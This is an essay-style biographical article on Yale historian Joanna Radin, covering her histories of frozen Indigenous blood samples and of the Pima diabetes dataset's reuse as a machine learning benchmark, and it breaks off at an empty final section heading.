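# Joanna Radin, historian of science and medicine at Yale

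## Training, appointments and honors

Joanna Radin is a historian of science and medicine at Yale University. She writes about what happens to blood and medical data after researchers take them from people, many of them Indigenous, and about the later researchers who put them to new uses. Her books, both published in 2017, are *Life on Ice*, a history of frozen blood, and *Cryopolitics*, a collection on efforts to freeze life that she edited with the anthropologist Emma Kowal. An article she published the same year traces how a table of diabetes measurements from an Indigenous community in Arizona came to be used in machine learning. A later project is about Michael Crichton, the Harvard-trained doctor who became a best-selling novelist.

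Most of this work is about reuse, which means using stored samples or data for something other than their original purpose. For example, one laboratory might draw blood to look for antibodies, and another might thaw it thirty years later to study its DNA. Or programmers might practice on a clinic's records.

### History and sociology of science

Radin trained at the University of Pennsylvania in history and sociology of science, a field that covers both scientists and doctors. The department's faculty use methods from the humanities and social sciences to examine how technical work relates to its material, social, political and cultural setting, according to the Sachs Program for Arts Innovation's *Department of History and Sociology of Science*.

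A biochemist studying a blood test, for example, wants to know whether it is accurate, while a historian of science is more likely to ask who paid for it, whose blood the laboratory used to develop it, how the vials stayed cold in transit, and why anyone thought the research question was worth pursuing. The answers bear on whether the laboratory should have had the blood at all and on what people later took the measurement to mean, though they rarely show that the measurement was wrong.

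In 2017, Radin spoke at a public forum on stored human tissue organized by the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine. The Consortium pointed its audience to the archives of scientists who had worked with human blood and heredity, including the papers of Baruch Blumberg and James Neel in Philadelphia and those of John Rodman Paul at Yale. Radin and Susan Lindee, a historian of genetics at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote "Patrons of the Human Experience", a history of the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research. The university lists it among Lindee's selected works.

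According to an early biography for the magazine Limn, Radin studies the "social and technical conditions of possibility" for present-day biomedicine and biotechnology, meaning what had to be in place before they could exist. Before anyone could compare the DNA of people on several continents, for instance, somebody had to collect and ship their blood, and an institution had to keep paying to store it frozen.

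### The dissertation on frozen blood

Radin received her PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2012, according to the university's notice *PhD Alum Joanna Radin featured in The New Yorker*. The notice announced that the magazine had picked her book *Life on Ice* for its "What We're Reading This Week" section. The book grew out of her dissertation, which had the working title "Life on Ice: Frozen Blood, Human History, and Biodiversity in a Genomic Age", according to *Joanna Radin*, from the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine. The Consortium supported the writing with a dissertation fellowship in 2010–2011.

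Radin writes in her abstract that anthropologists had long gathered objects and stories from communities they believed were disappearing. In the late 1950s, new cold-storage equipment let researchers do something similar with blood, which they took from people in remote regions and froze. Scientists returned to the frozen samples after the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) arrived in the late 1980s. PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to study, so even a small, old sample can be informative.

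The two events are about thirty years apart, and Radin's questions arise from that gap. She asked what it means to possess blood from people so distant in place and time, and who gets to "author" the accounts of identity and health that scientists draw from it. She also asked how genomics turns very different bodies into standardized sources of "biovalue", roughly the worth that others can extract from living material. Her last question, a more philosophical one, was how cold storage affects the line between life and death.

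A biobank is an organized store of human biological samples, such as blood, that researchers keep for study. Many of the older collections were closer to a professor's freezer than to a formal institution. Nathaniel Comfort, a historian of medicine at Johns Hopkins who wrote a commentary for the Consortium on the 2017 forum, observed that one could describe a person by their labor, their relationships or their property, but "not all of them freeze. Blood does." Freezing lets a scientist preserve a sample for decades and bring it from a remote village to a modern laboratory, and Comfort argued that it also helps turn a part of a person into a commodity. He drew a comparison with the cancer cells of Henrietta Lacks, an American patient whose cells gave rise to the oldest human cell line still in use. George Gey, the physician who first grew the cells, gave them away, and they had almost no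 price although they were enormously useful. DNA became a commodity later, in a more commercial period, and companies now trade in the sequence information.

Even when a biobank is under national control, the people who supplied the blood can still have little say. In another commentary for the Consortium, Yulia Egorova, an anthropologist at Durham University, described how Mexican advocates of a national genome project argued for keeping the country's DNA in Mexico and away from outside researchers. The project celebrated the nation's Indigenous roots while Indigenous communities continued to face everyday contempt.

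Informed consent, the rule that people must understand and agree to research on them before it begins, is supposed to give donors a say. The rule works tolerably well for a single study with a stated aim. It works less well when samples are reused in ways that donors could not have foreseen. Nobody who gave blood in 1960, for example, could have agreed to PCR, which did not exist yet. Researchers can ask in advance for permission to do any future research, but then it is hard to say what the donor has understood. They can also go back and ask again, but this may be impossible if the donors have died or the records are poor, and it leaves open whether a relative or a community may answer for them.

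Kenneth Weiss, a geneticist and anthropologist at Penn State with experience of samples from the Amazon, addressed the issue in his response to the forum. He preferred properly informed consent with enforceable limits to open-ended permission, and thought scientists should stop using old samples if the people concerned object. He added that the criteria for consent had changed since the early collections and that returning samples is difficult. But he also found the discussion unfair to geneticists. He thought much of the collecting was harmless, even where it was selfish, and suspected that historians' criticisms were a little too easy.

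That complaint has some merit against anyone who treats every collector as a thief, but it seems weaker against Radin. According to Egorova, Radin acknowledged at the forum that collectors often meant well, but argued that their work could still help revive biological explanations of human difference. Weiss and Radin could agree about the collectors' motives in the 1960s and still disagree about how much those motives matter.

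### Yale

Radin's first academic post was at Yale. Her old department at the University of Pennsylvania announced in *Joanna Radin hired at Yale* that she would be a tenure-track assistant professor in the Yale School of Medicine's Section of the History of Medicine. She was to have a secondary appointment in anthropology and help create a master's program in medical anthropology. The announcement is undated, but a Consortium news item from about 2013 already lists her as assistant professor of the history of medicine and of history, which puts the move close to her doctorate. By then she was also guest-editing a special issue of *Social Studies of Science*, one of the main journals in her field.

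An early profile, Design Observer's *Joanna Radin*, lists her as affiliated with the history and anthropology departments while she was working on her book about frozen blood. She was still an assistant professor when the book was published, according to the author's note to *Life on Ice*, and the Consortium listed the same rank at its forum on September 28, 2017. She must have been promoted after that, since the University of Chicago Press's undated author page, *Joanna Radin*, lists her as associate professor of the history of medicine, with the same appointments in history and anthropology.

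Yale's Section of the History of Medicine is in the medical school, but the university's graduate program in the history of science and medicine is a semi-autonomous track within the Department of History, and its students receive degrees in history. *History of Science and Medicine*, the graduate bulletin Yale had online in July 2026, lists Radin as one of sixteen core faculty but does not give ranks. Bill Rankin chairs the program, and Naomi Rogers is its director of graduate studies.

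Radin's teaching extends beyond the study of blood. Yale University's *History of Science, Medicine, and Public Health (HSHM)*, an undergraduate course list from the same period, includes a seminar she teaches with Noreen Khawaja called "Critical Theories of Science and Religion". It covers the Catholicism of several thinkers who shaped the modern study of science and technology, including Donna Haraway and Bruno Latour, and what kind of world a Catholic science might have made. A reviewer whom Radin quotes in her profile for Women Also Know History, a directory of historians, had already remarked on the connection that *Life on Ice* draws between Christianity and cryobiology, the study of living matter at low temperatures.

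### "Biological futures" and the Max Planck Institute

In the same profile, Radin calls her subject "biological futures", meaning the ideas, materials, ethics and practices that have shaped what people now know about life and what they think it could become. She looks for them in forward-looking projects in biomedicine, anthropology, computing and ecology from the twentieth century to the present.

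Radin studies the futures that people in the past imagined, spent money on and wrote down. A scientist who freezes blood for later study is guessing what later scientists will want, and a historian can use that guess as evidence whether or not it came true. Radin applies the same thinking to reproduction, conservation and the hope of immortality, all areas in which people have frozen living things for later use. Her interest in Crichton is also part of this work, and by the time of the 2017 forum she was investigating how science fiction had shaped expectations of biomedicine.

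Radin has also applied this approach to current affairs. In 2018, after members of Congress questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, she wrote an article for *The Washington Post* under a headline about lawmakers needing to look in the mirror.

The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* links Radin to a department called Ideals and Practices of Rationality and a research group on twentieth-century histories of knowledge about human variation, both at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin. The group's subject is very close to that of her dissertation. A separate publication record lists both Radin and Lindee under the rationality department. The society gives no dates for either of Radin's affiliations. They may well have been visiting stays, since her biographies from about 2013 onward consistently place her at Yale.

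### Prizes

Two scholarly societies gave Radin prizes for articles in successive years. The first was the 2017 John C. Burnham Early Career Award, which the Forum for History of Human Science presented at the annual meeting of the History of Science Society. The human sciences are those that study people, such as anthropology and psychology. The winning article, "Rescaling Colonial Life From the Indigenous to the Alien", is about how people in the late twentieth century looked for humanity's biological future, and is related to her work on frozen blood. According to the call for entries, History of Anthropology Review's *TWO FHHS PRIZE ANNOUNCEMENTS* (2017), the competition was for unpublished manuscripts by early-career researchers and carried a $500 honorarium.

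The second came from historians of computing, which is more surprising for someone in a medical school. Radin won the Mahoney Prize for "Digital Natives: How Medical and Indigenous Histories Matter for Big Data", her 2017 article on the Arizona diabetes data in the journal *Osiris*. The Special Interest Group in Computers, Information, and Society (SIGCIS) awards the prize for an outstanding article in the history of computing and information technology, and presents it at the annual meeting of the Society for the History of Technology. It too carries $500. In SIGCIS's citation, *2018 Mahoney Prize* (2018), the committee praised the depth of the article's research and its contribution to several literatures.

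The committee also highlighted Radin's argument that research can reproduce patterns of settler colonialism, in which newcomers stay and take over land and government from Indigenous peoples. In other forms of colonialism, officials and traders extract what they can and eventually go home. Because settlers remain, many historians see the taking of land and power as ongoing, with effects on what people can farm, eat and earn long after the first seizure of land. If they are right, a medical study of an Indigenous community's illness may be a study of those effects, even if it records only body measurements. Through the study itself, outsiders may also once again take something of value and keep control of it.

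The article contributed to the history of computing because the measurements became a benchmark dataset, a fixed, shared collection of data on which researchers test and compare learning algorithms. These programs find patterns in examples and use them to make predictions. Researchers usually let a program work on part of the data, hold back the rest, and count how often it predicts the held-back answers correctly. Two researchers who have never met can compare their scores because both used the same table. So nobody wants the table to change, and it can stay in use for decades while the lives of the people in it change. Researchers also don't need to care what the numbers are about. SIGCIS noted in its citation that people have used this dataset in projects "far removed from diabetes".

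## The history of frozen blood

*Life on Ice* begins before the Cold War, with scientists who wanted to know how cold a living thing could get and still recover. Radin then follows the researchers who used those scientists' methods to store blood from Indigenous communities, and ends with the argument over what should happen to that blood now.

### Learning to keep blood

The main figure in the early history is Basile Luyet, a Swiss Catholic priest and biophysicist who helped found cryobiology. He studied "latent life", a condition in which a cell or organism shows no activity but can start again when warmed. The practical obstacle was ice, because as water freezes around a cell, the remaining fluid becomes saltier and draws water out of the cell. Crystals may also form inside the cell and damage it. In 1949 researchers discovered that glycerol, a syrupy alcohol, prevents much of this harm.

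Cattle breeders were interested in freezing because frozen semen from one bull could inseminate whole herds. Sarah Ferber, a historian, writes mostly about the ethics of collecting in *Joanna Radin, Life on Ice* (2018), but she includes the breeders' commercial motive among the things Radin explains well. By the 1960s scientists also had mechanical laboratory freezers, and dry ice to keep samples cold in transit, which together formed a "cold chain". A tube of blood from a village in the Amazon had to stay cold in a flask, on a boat, on an aircraft and then in a freezer for as long as anyone might want it. If the chain broke at any point, the sample could spoil.

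Much of what the collectors kept was serum, the fluid left over when blood clots. Serum contains no living cells, so freezing it only keeps its proteins, including antibodies, from breaking down. So the term "latent life" describes some of the contents of these freezers much better than others.

Radin claims that the freezing of blood became "literally and figuratively intermingled with Christian salvation histories". Kara Swanson, a legal historian who has written about blood, milk and sperm banks, found little to support this, because Radin has no good evidence that Luyet connected his religion to his science. Swanson seems right about "literally", but "figuratively" is easier to defend, since later collectors did hope that frozen blood held gifts for the future. Swanson also found a factual error. Radin writes that until 1937 doctors could transfuse blood only immediately after collection,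 but they were using sodium citrate to stabilize it by 1915 and gave stored blood to soldiers in the First World War. The mistake barely affects the book's argument, which is about keeping blood for decades.

### Salvage

Two chapters take their titles from phrases the scientists used, and each phrase stands for a different reason to collect blood. One is "as yet unknown". John Rodman Paul, a Yale physician, promoted serological epidemiology, which uses the antibodies in a population's serum to work out which infections people have had. Researchers can test serum frozen in 1955 for a virus that nobody identified until 1965, so the scientists who collect the serum don't need to know what later researchers will look for.

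The other phrase is "before it's too late". After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists worried about radiation from further nuclear attacks and about the chemicals entering food and daily life. To measure their effects on human bodies, scientists wanted a comparison group that had not been exposed. James Neel, an American geneticist, and others thought they could find one among peoples who, as they saw it, still lived much as everyone's ancestors had. Radin describes Neel's aim as preserving an unspoiled sample of humanity's genetic heritage.

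The largest effort was the International Biological Program, which ran from 1964 to 1974 and included a section on human adaptability. By 1974 its researchers had made 800 field visits and had measured or sampled more than 1.25 million people, Indigenous and non-Indigenous. The organizers were especially interested in what they called "simple societies", and expected shop-bought food and other novelties to permanently change the bodies of people in them. In "Latent Life", her 2013 article on tissue preservation in the program, Radin reports that the participants regarded the collecting as a public good. They believed the bodies of people in these societies might carry markers of heredity and adaptation that could help solve health problems everywhere. Some scientists at the time questioned these assumptions.

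The scientists raised money from the US armed forces and from federal agencies responsible for atomic energy, health research and basic science, according to Ferber. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, adds in *The Many Places of Cold War Science* that some of the money arrived as scientific diplomacy. He approves of how Radin treats the Cold War as a setting that gave scientists motives and funds, without making it her explicit subject. This lets her write about colonialism in the same story. A collector could worry about fallout and also rely on access opened by a colonial government.

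Radin calls this blood collecting "salvage biology". Salvage here means collecting material from peoples or species thought to be disappearing, so that something of them is kept. She took the word from the anthropologist Jacob Gruber, who in 1970 criticized "salvage anthropology", the rush to study supposedly Stone Age tribes before modern life reached them. The collectors froze blood because they doubted that Indigenous peoples would survive, at least as distinct peoples, and were optimistic about what laboratories would later be able to do with it.

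Radin objects that the blood's value as a baseline depended on treating its donors as people outside history. She writes that the collectors saw them "not as members of dynamic and evolving communities but as frozen baselines". She thinks this also affected how scientists understood illness. If a community has a high rate of some infection, a researcher interested in adaptation asks what in these people's biology makes them susceptible or resistant. Someone else might ask about the water supply, which leads more directly to doing something about the infection.

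I find the criticism of the baseline convincing by the collectors' own standards. They worked largely in colonies and newly independent countries, where outsiders had long been changing how people lived, so an untouched comparison group was never really available. The samples could still be scientifically useful, because serum can show that someone had been exposed to a virus whether or not that person was considered primitive.

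### The blood from Léopoldville

The best-known example of a successful reuse is a blood sample from the Belgian Congo. In 1959 the American geneticist Arno Motulsky was collecting blood there for research on inherited traits and malaria, and one sample came from a man in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa. In 1985, four years after doctors first recognized AIDS, epidemiologists testing old African samples found evidence of HIV-1 in the man's sample. It remains the oldest known trace of the virus.

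The first finding relied on antibodies, which show that a person's immune system has responded to an infection but provide little evidence of the virus's ancestry. To study that ancestry, researchers used PCR to recover short fragments of the virus's genetic sequence, which they published in 1998. HIV accumulates mutations at a roughly predictable rate, so an old sequence with a known date helps scientists estimate when strains separated. The 1998 team dated the common ancestor of the main group of strains to the 1940s or early 1950s. Later researchers, who also had a sample from 1960, moved that date back to the early twentieth century. By either estimate, the virus had been spreading among people for decades before doctors noticed it.

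Nobody could have planned this study in 1959, so a rule limiting each sample to its original purpose would have prevented it. Radin devotes a chapter to the collectors' hope that their samples would have uses "as yet unknown", and this study was one such use.

The man from Léopoldville could not have consented to any of it, and an open-ended form would not have told him what he was agreeing to. American law would not have helped him even if it had applied in the Congo, because Congress did not pass the National Research Act, which set the rules for research on human subjects, until 1974. According to *The Imperial Logic of American Bioethics*, those rules are organized around protecting the individual and have kept the same basic structure ever since.

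It is hard to identify much harm to the man whose blood was reused, and the knowledge gained was plainly valuable. A more awkward problem is that a finding about where an epidemic began also concerns everyone else who lives there. They may bear the stigma, and he could not have consented on their behalf. It is also risky to generalize from the Léopoldville sample, which is famous because it was exceptional among the hundreds of thousands that scientists froze. It is a good argument for keeping some old blood, but a weaker one for letting scientists alone decide how long to keep all of it.

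### Claims on the freezer

Most reuse of frozen blood was less dramatic. Robert Kirk, an English biologist who settled in Australia in the 1950s, collected blood from Aboriginal communities and used differences in its proteins to study ancient migration. After he retired in 1987, colleagues extracted DNA from a few hundred of the samples for similar research. In the 1990s some scientists began to worry about whether this was ethical, and the institute's director eventually closed the collection to research.

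By then Indigenous groups were campaigning for museums to return ancestral remains, and some came to see stored blood the same way. The Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, objected when university researchers used their samples for purposes other than the one they had understood. After a long legal fight, they won a settlement and recovered the 151 remaining samples. The Yanomami, who live in the Amazon, asked American laboratories for blood that researchers had taken in the 1960s and 1970s. Yanomami representatives said that preserving it kept the dead from fully leaving the world of the living, though Yanomami beliefs are more varied than the press coverage suggested. The shaman Davi Kopenawa took part in its return. Wellerstein notes that communities buried returned samples ceremonially, as human remains.

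Better consent forms would address only one of these two complaints. The Havasupai objected to particular studies, and a more specific agreement might have prevented the dispute. For the Yanomami, the storage itself was a harm, even if no one ever used the samples. According to Ferber's summary of the book, donors in general agreed to give blood but did not know that scientists would store it for decades, and did not approve its many later uses. Some of their descendants also fear racial profiling, or that genetic findings will undermine their claims to land. A study that concludes a people's ancestors came from elsewhere could hurt their case in court, even if it is carefully worded.

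Radin also reports the opposing view of some anthropologists, who argue that the samples "belong to mankind's patrimony" and so are not for any one community to withdraw. This argument has some merit when the research could help people everywhere. But the collectors chose these communities for blood they thought was distinctive, so it is odd to say that the blood belongs equally to everybody.

New Books Network's *Joanna Radin, "Life on Ice"*, a summary accompanying an interview about the book, connects it to debates over why informed consent is insufficient and how to involve communities better. Radin asks researchers to recognize continuing obligations to the people the blood came from and to their descendants, but she does not propose a rule to replace informed consent. She ends by asking, "What are the problems for which preservation provides solutions?" A lab manager who has received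 a letter from a tribal council about stored blood might want more definite guidance, though the right answer probably varies by country. In *Indigenous blood and ethical regimes in the United States and Australia since the 1960s*, Radin and Kowal compared an American collection with an Australian one and found that scientific knowledge and ethical rules had developed together, but differently in each place.

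The two have also suggested that old blood samples, instead of being returned, could be used in new research if it served futures that Indigenous communities themselves want. A similar arrangement already exists in Alaska. *The Alaska Area Specimen Bank* (Parkinson, Hennessy and colleagues, 2013) describes a store, managed jointly by tribal and federal bodies, of 266,353 specimens from 83,841 people, left over from research, public health investigations and clinical tests. The specimens are still being reused, and the communities have a formal part in deciding on that reuse.

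### *Cryopolitics*

Radin and Kowal's edited book extends the argument beyond blood. They use the term "cryopolitics" for how freezing living matter changes relations between life, death and time, and who gains power by it. Radin had earlier given the word a narrower meaning. In a passage from a talk by Kim TallBear, reproduced by the research group Indigenous STS, it is a strategy for dealing with "the appropriate use of old tissue for new purposes".

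The later version builds on the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He contrasted the power of kings to kill their subjects or let them live with the power of modern states, which try to keep populations healthy through measures such as vaccination and let some people die by neglect. He called the modern kind biopower and summed it up as "make live and let die". In a short essay that shares its title with the book *Cryopolitics* (2017), Kowal and Radin change one part of the formula, writing that freezing is an effort to "make live and not let die". For instance, a zoo that freezes cells from its last few frogs can put off admitting that the species is finished. According to the publisher, the book's contributors examine mass death in a pandemic and attempts to defer the deaths of individuals, species and races.

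The anthropologist Frédéric Keck wrote the pandemic chapter, which discusses stockpiles of vaccines and antivirals as preparation for a disaster whose timing nobody can predict. In another chapter, Deborah Bird Rose considers what she calls the zone of the incomplete. Kowal and Radin report her view that life on ice is a poor sort of death, because freezing can suspend dying as well as living. Her view is close to the Yanomami complaint, which Radin describes in similar language in *Life on Ice*.

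In *Beyond the Life/Not Life Binary*, TallBear (2017), a scholar of Indigenous peoples and science, gives a feminist and Indigenous reading of the whole practice and argues that projects to save Indigenous DNA are "predicated on indigenous death". If geneticists expected a people to be around in a hundred years, they could plan to ask them for blood then. The argument works best against the salvage projects of the 1960s. It applies less well to serum banks, because their purpose is to keep blood from a particular year, and scientists would want samples from thriving populations too.

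The most developed criticism of cryopolitics is about the term "latent life". In *Anticipating and suspending* (2024), the German sociologist Thomas Lemke credits the book with prompting research on everything from seed vaults to human milk banks, but finds the term misleading. He argues that "latent" implies life hidden in the frozen material, when observers can only tell that it was viable after it revives. He also warns against treating cold as unique, since drying, lack of oxygen and high salt can also stop an organism's metabolism. He prefers "suspended life" because freezing puts off both life and death.

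Radin and Kowal partly answer this by using "latent life" for a way of thinking that organizes what people do, without claiming that every tube contains something alive. That helps with the serum, but it also gives the term a second meaning, since Luyet used it for a condition of actual organisms that he could test by warming them up. Lemke's word seems better for the biology, while Radin's better conveys what the collectors hoped for.

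In October 2019, Radin gave a seminar at Harvard titled "Rescaling Colonial Life: From the Indigenous to the Alien", according to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine. She and Kowal returned to cryopolitics in a foreword to *After Ice* (Ruiz, Schönach and Shields, 2024), a collection on the place of cold in a warming world.

### Reviews of *Life on Ice*

Ferber called the book a "marvellous study" and admired Radin for telling the scientists' stories without setting out to judge them. Her main doubt is about sentences in which objects do things. Radin describes a freezer of samples as "a secular reliquary of latent life" and as a machine that produces biological and social innovations. Ferber accepts that some descendants attribute life or even will to the blood, but wonders whether a historian should do the same. I would press the point harder, because people decided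 to fill those freezers and keep paying for the electricity, and in a book about obligations to donors it matters who those people were.

A reviewer for H-Net, an online network for scholars, had a related complaint. The reviewer liked Radin's lively style but thought her many metaphors sometimes obscured the message. The language of ghosts and spirits works best in the chapters on repatriation, where some of the people involved do believe that the dead are being held back, and is less helpful in an account of refrigeration.

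Wellerstein was more concerned with structure. He reviewed *Life on Ice* alongside a history of phytotrons, elaborate Cold War greenhouses for controlled experiments on plants, whose author had particular buildings to write about. Radin has no central institution or discipline, so she follows the blood, which takes her from a priest's laboratory to the Amazon. Wellerstein thought the book's threads tended to diverge, but concluded that she makes it work.

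Swanson found the book difficult for newcomers. Radin mentions the evolutionary theorist Alfred Russel Wallace by surname only, and does not define "cline", the biologists' word for a gradual change in a trait across a region. Swanson also noticed that Radin emphasizes Luyet's priesthood but does not explore the faith of the later collectors. This criticism is fair and probably her most serious, because those men did the collecting that the book is mainly about, and their beliefs should matter at least as much as his if religion shaped the project.

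A reviewer for *The American Archivist* thought Radin's questions also applied to paper and digital records, and gave the example of the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. The Stasi collected vast amounts of personal information without consent, and archivists now make it available to readers. A laboratory can return a vial of blood, but the reviewer could not see what the equivalent would be for a file.

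## The history of the Pima diabetes dataset

Radin came to machine learning through a conversation with Cynthia Rudin, which she recounts in *Digital Natives* (2017). Rudin, a machine learning researcher, was helping the electricity company Con Edison predict fires in New York's underground power grid. These fires can cause manhole covers to explode. Radin asked whether Rudin collected the data for testing her algorithms herself. Rudin said she used free, existing datasets, and one she listed was "Pima".

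Radin knew the name "Pima" from her research on frozen blood. Scientists have long used it for the Akimel O'odham, or River People, many of whom live in the Gila River Indian Community outside Phoenix, Arizona. By one account, Spanish settlers asked them who they were and took the name from a reply that meant "I don't know".

Rudin's Pima turned out to be the same people, and Radin began to trace how their medical records had reached a mathematician in New York. By 2014 this was a project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin. According to the project page (2014), statisticians valued the data for its "quantitative complexity" and had no interest in its content. Radin's article appeared in 2017 in a volume of *Osiris* on the history of big data.

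### The Gila River study

The ancestors of the Akimel O'odham dug irrigation canals up to ten feet deep and thirty feet wide, and the community farmed along the Gila River for centuries. The United States annexed the region after its war with Mexico and created the reservation in 1859. In the 1870s and 1880s, non-Native farmers upstream built dams and diversions that cut off the water. The anthropologist Frank Russell wrote to his employer in 1902 that people were starving, and that he was therefore getting specimens he couldn't otherwise have obtained. The specimens included farming tools that were useless without the river.

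At about the same time, another anthropologist, Aleš Hrdlička, reported a single case of diabetes in the community. Over the next forty years the community went through famine, and the government sent canned and processed food. Tribal members have since argued that losing their farms and changing their diet caused the obesity and diabetes that followed. Many scientists looked for a hereditary cause. James Neel, the geneticist who had wanted blood from unexposed peoples, proposed in 1962 that some populations had evolved a "thrifty genotype", which helped them survive famine but made them prone to diabetes once food was plentiful.

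These explanations are compatible, since a thrifty genotype would do little damage until the diet changed. But genes can't have changed much in two or three generations, so if Hrdlička's count was roughly right, something else must have set off the epidemic. Radin cites critics who think the emphasis on genes left some community members feeling that diabetes was unavoidable.

Researchers from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, discovered the epidemic by accident in 1963 while surveying the community for rheumatoid arthritis. In 1965 they began a study of diabetes, asking every resident aged five or over to come for an examination about every two years. They planned to continue for ten years but went on for more than forty. *Diabetes incidence and prevalence in Pima Indians*, published in 1978, reported that new cases were 19 times as common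 as in the mostly white city of Rochester, Minnesota. The researchers used a stricter definition of diabetes than usual, so loose diagnosis does not explain the gap.

For decades the researchers mainly observed. They added prevention programs after critics complained that the findings had not directly benefited the participants, but rates of diabetes and obesity in the community had not noticeably fallen by the end of the century. In 1996, the NIH funded its first large prevention program there and published a pamphlet that called the Pima "pathfinders for health" and thanked them for their "great gift to the world". Radin reports a suspicion that the pamphlet was meant to soothe people who felt like guinea pigs. In a later copy, *The Pima Indian Pathfinder for health*, the NIH epidemiologist William Knowler remarks that this community of 11,000 may be the smallest town in the country with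 its own dialysis center. The passage then discusses which genes might be responsible.

### From patient records to a benchmark

In 1981 Knowler and three colleagues published diabetes rates for 3,137 people whom they had examined at least twice. In 1988 a group from the NIH and Johns Hopkins University converted some of the study's records into a computer-readable form to test ADAP, an early neural network, a program that adjusts many simple connections until its outputs fit the examples it has seen. They trained it on 576 cases and then had it forecast which of another 192 women would develop diabetes within five years.

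ADAP gave each woman a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers used 0.448 as the cutoff for predicting diabetes. According to the description that accompanies the data, the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), ADAP correctly classified 76% of the women who had diabetes (its sensitivity) and 76% of those who did not (its specificity). About 35% of the women in the full dataset have a positive result, so predicting that no one had diabetes would be correct about 65% of the time but would miss every woman who had it.

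The ADAP team's first reason for choosing this population was that its location on a reservation made it easy to recognize. Radin objects that the team treated a political boundary as if it had created a natural laboratory. The team also cited the NIH's continuous study of the community since 1965, the standard definition of diabetes that doctors already had, and the investigators' own familiarity with the data and trust in it.

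The data reached people like Rudin through a repository of datasets that David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), had started with several fellow students in 1987. Aha had heard people at conferences call for a repository and thought it would not exist until somebody had gathered a reasonable number of datasets. He recalled announcing it when he had about 25. Vincent Sigillito of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory donated the Pima data in May 1990. Radin attributes the donation to Sigillito's personal connection with Aha, whose postdoctoral work at Johns Hopkins he sponsored.

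Some donors of medical data insisted that anyone who used it cite it accurately. Radin points out that this protected the credit due to researchers and their funders. The donors considered the patients sufficiently protected because their names had been removed.

The Pima Indian Diabetes Dataset (PIDD) has eight measurements and an outcome for each of 768 women aged 21 or over.

| Column | Average or total in the dataset | Invented woman |
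|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | 3.8 | 4 |
| Plasma glucose, two hours into a glucose tolerance test | 120.9 | 139 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 69.1 | 74 |
| Skin fold thickness at the triceps (mm) | 20.5 | 27 |
| Insulin after two hours (mu U/ml) | 79.8 | 110 |
| Body mass index | 32.0 | 34.1 |
| Diabetes pedigree function | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Age | 33.2 | 41 |
| Diabetes | 268 of 768 | Yes |

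A programmer can learn from this row that a heavy woman of 41 had been pregnant four times and had diabetes. The row omits her name, the year of her examination, what she ate, whether her grandparents had farmed, and what anyone told her about the later use of her results. These omissions matter little for comparing two algorithms but a great deal for understanding why she was ill.

Aha told Radin that the dataset became popular because its subject seemed important and its tables were small enough to work with. He thought even its missing values added to the appeal, since real data is untidy. The institute's description, however, lists no missing values. Both accounts could be right if whoever prepared the file entered zeros for missing measurements.

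Radin criticizes the diabetes pedigree function more than any other column in the dataset. This number combines the diabetes history of a woman's relatives, from parents and grandparents to first cousins, with how closely each is related to her by blood. The scientists used it to estimate her inherited risk without DNA. Radin writes that it devalued Akimel O'odham ideas of kinship, which extend across the community and to animals and landscapes.

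This is not a very persuasive criticism of a medical risk score, because the score's designers were estimating inheritance and did not need to settle who counts as family. A better objection, and one closer to Radin's history, is that relatives usually share meals as well as genes, and on this reservation they also shared the loss of the river and the government's canned food. A high score could reflect any of these, so the score may predict diabetes quite well and still be a poor measure of heredity.

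### Labor, control and consent

Radin first describes giving data as invisible labor, meaning work that an institution depends on but does not record, credit or properly pay. She takes the idea partly from the social critic Ivan Illich, who wrote about "shadow work", and partly from sociologists who studied how hospitals took nurses' work for granted. Melinda Cooper and Catherine Waldby have applied it to research subjects. They argue that bioethics, by insisting that subjects are volunteers, has kept them outside labor law and helped keep their compensation low. In the 1990s, Gila River participants continued to receive medical care, along with $50, transportation and a meal each time they came for tests. The repository's home page thanked the "donors" of its data, meaning the scientists who had sent in the files.

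"Labor" is a reasonable word for what a woman did at the clinic, where she gave up hours to drink glucose and have blood drawn. The word fits the data's later use as a benchmark less well, because she did nothing further when a programmer downloaded the results. If she has a claim at that stage, it is probably to some say over what she helped produce, and it would be odd to calculate that claim as a wage.

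Radin takes her title from "digital natives", the consultant Marc Prensky's phrase for students who grew up with computers, and uses it to compare free data with supposedly free land. Settlers called land an empty frontier when they did not recognize the claims of the people living there. Radin thinks researchers who treat data as a common resource can make the same mistake. Once the Pima data had left the reservation, the community no longer controlled who used it or why.

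To show the harm this did, she quotes Richard Narcia, then the community's lieutenant governor, who told a Senate committee in 2000 that it had lost "direct control over intervention in and treatment of serious diseases". The quotation is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Narcia was talking about treating disease, and a community could lose control of its health care even if no one put its data online. The history of the donation is enough to show that the community lost control over the dataset.

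Finally, Radin considers proposed remedies. Some scholars had suggested a "data ethics" modeled on bioethics, but she thinks it would have the same problem as bioethics, where informed consent does not deal well with unforeseen uses. In the 1990s the organizers of the Human Genome Diversity Project, an effort to collect DNA from many peoples, tried to improve on individual consent by asking whole groups, but that did not solve the problem. Internet users now face a version of it that one critic calls "click here to consent forever". Radin also finds admirable the information scholar Christine Borgman's goal of giving everyone who produces data proper credit through citation, but she doubts that the people the data came from would want a citation.

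Radin would rather begin with a detailed history of how the data came to exist, and involve the people it came from in deciding what happens next. She finds some support among machine learning researchers. Lorenza Saitta complained at a 1995 workshop that the repository let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements to existing algorithms. In *Learning in the "Real World"* (1998), Saitta and Neri contrasted building a real application with "the popular practice of exploiting ready-to-use data sets", and wanted the eventual user to take an active part in the design.

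Radin says Saitta and Neri's conclusions were not radically different from those of Indigenous studies scholars who argue for self-determination. That seems generous, because the user they have in mind is someone like an engineer or a doctor who will rely on the finished program. A woman whose blood sugar is in the training data may not be a user, and the program could suit the doctor perfectly while she still has no say.

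### Whether anonymous reuse does harm

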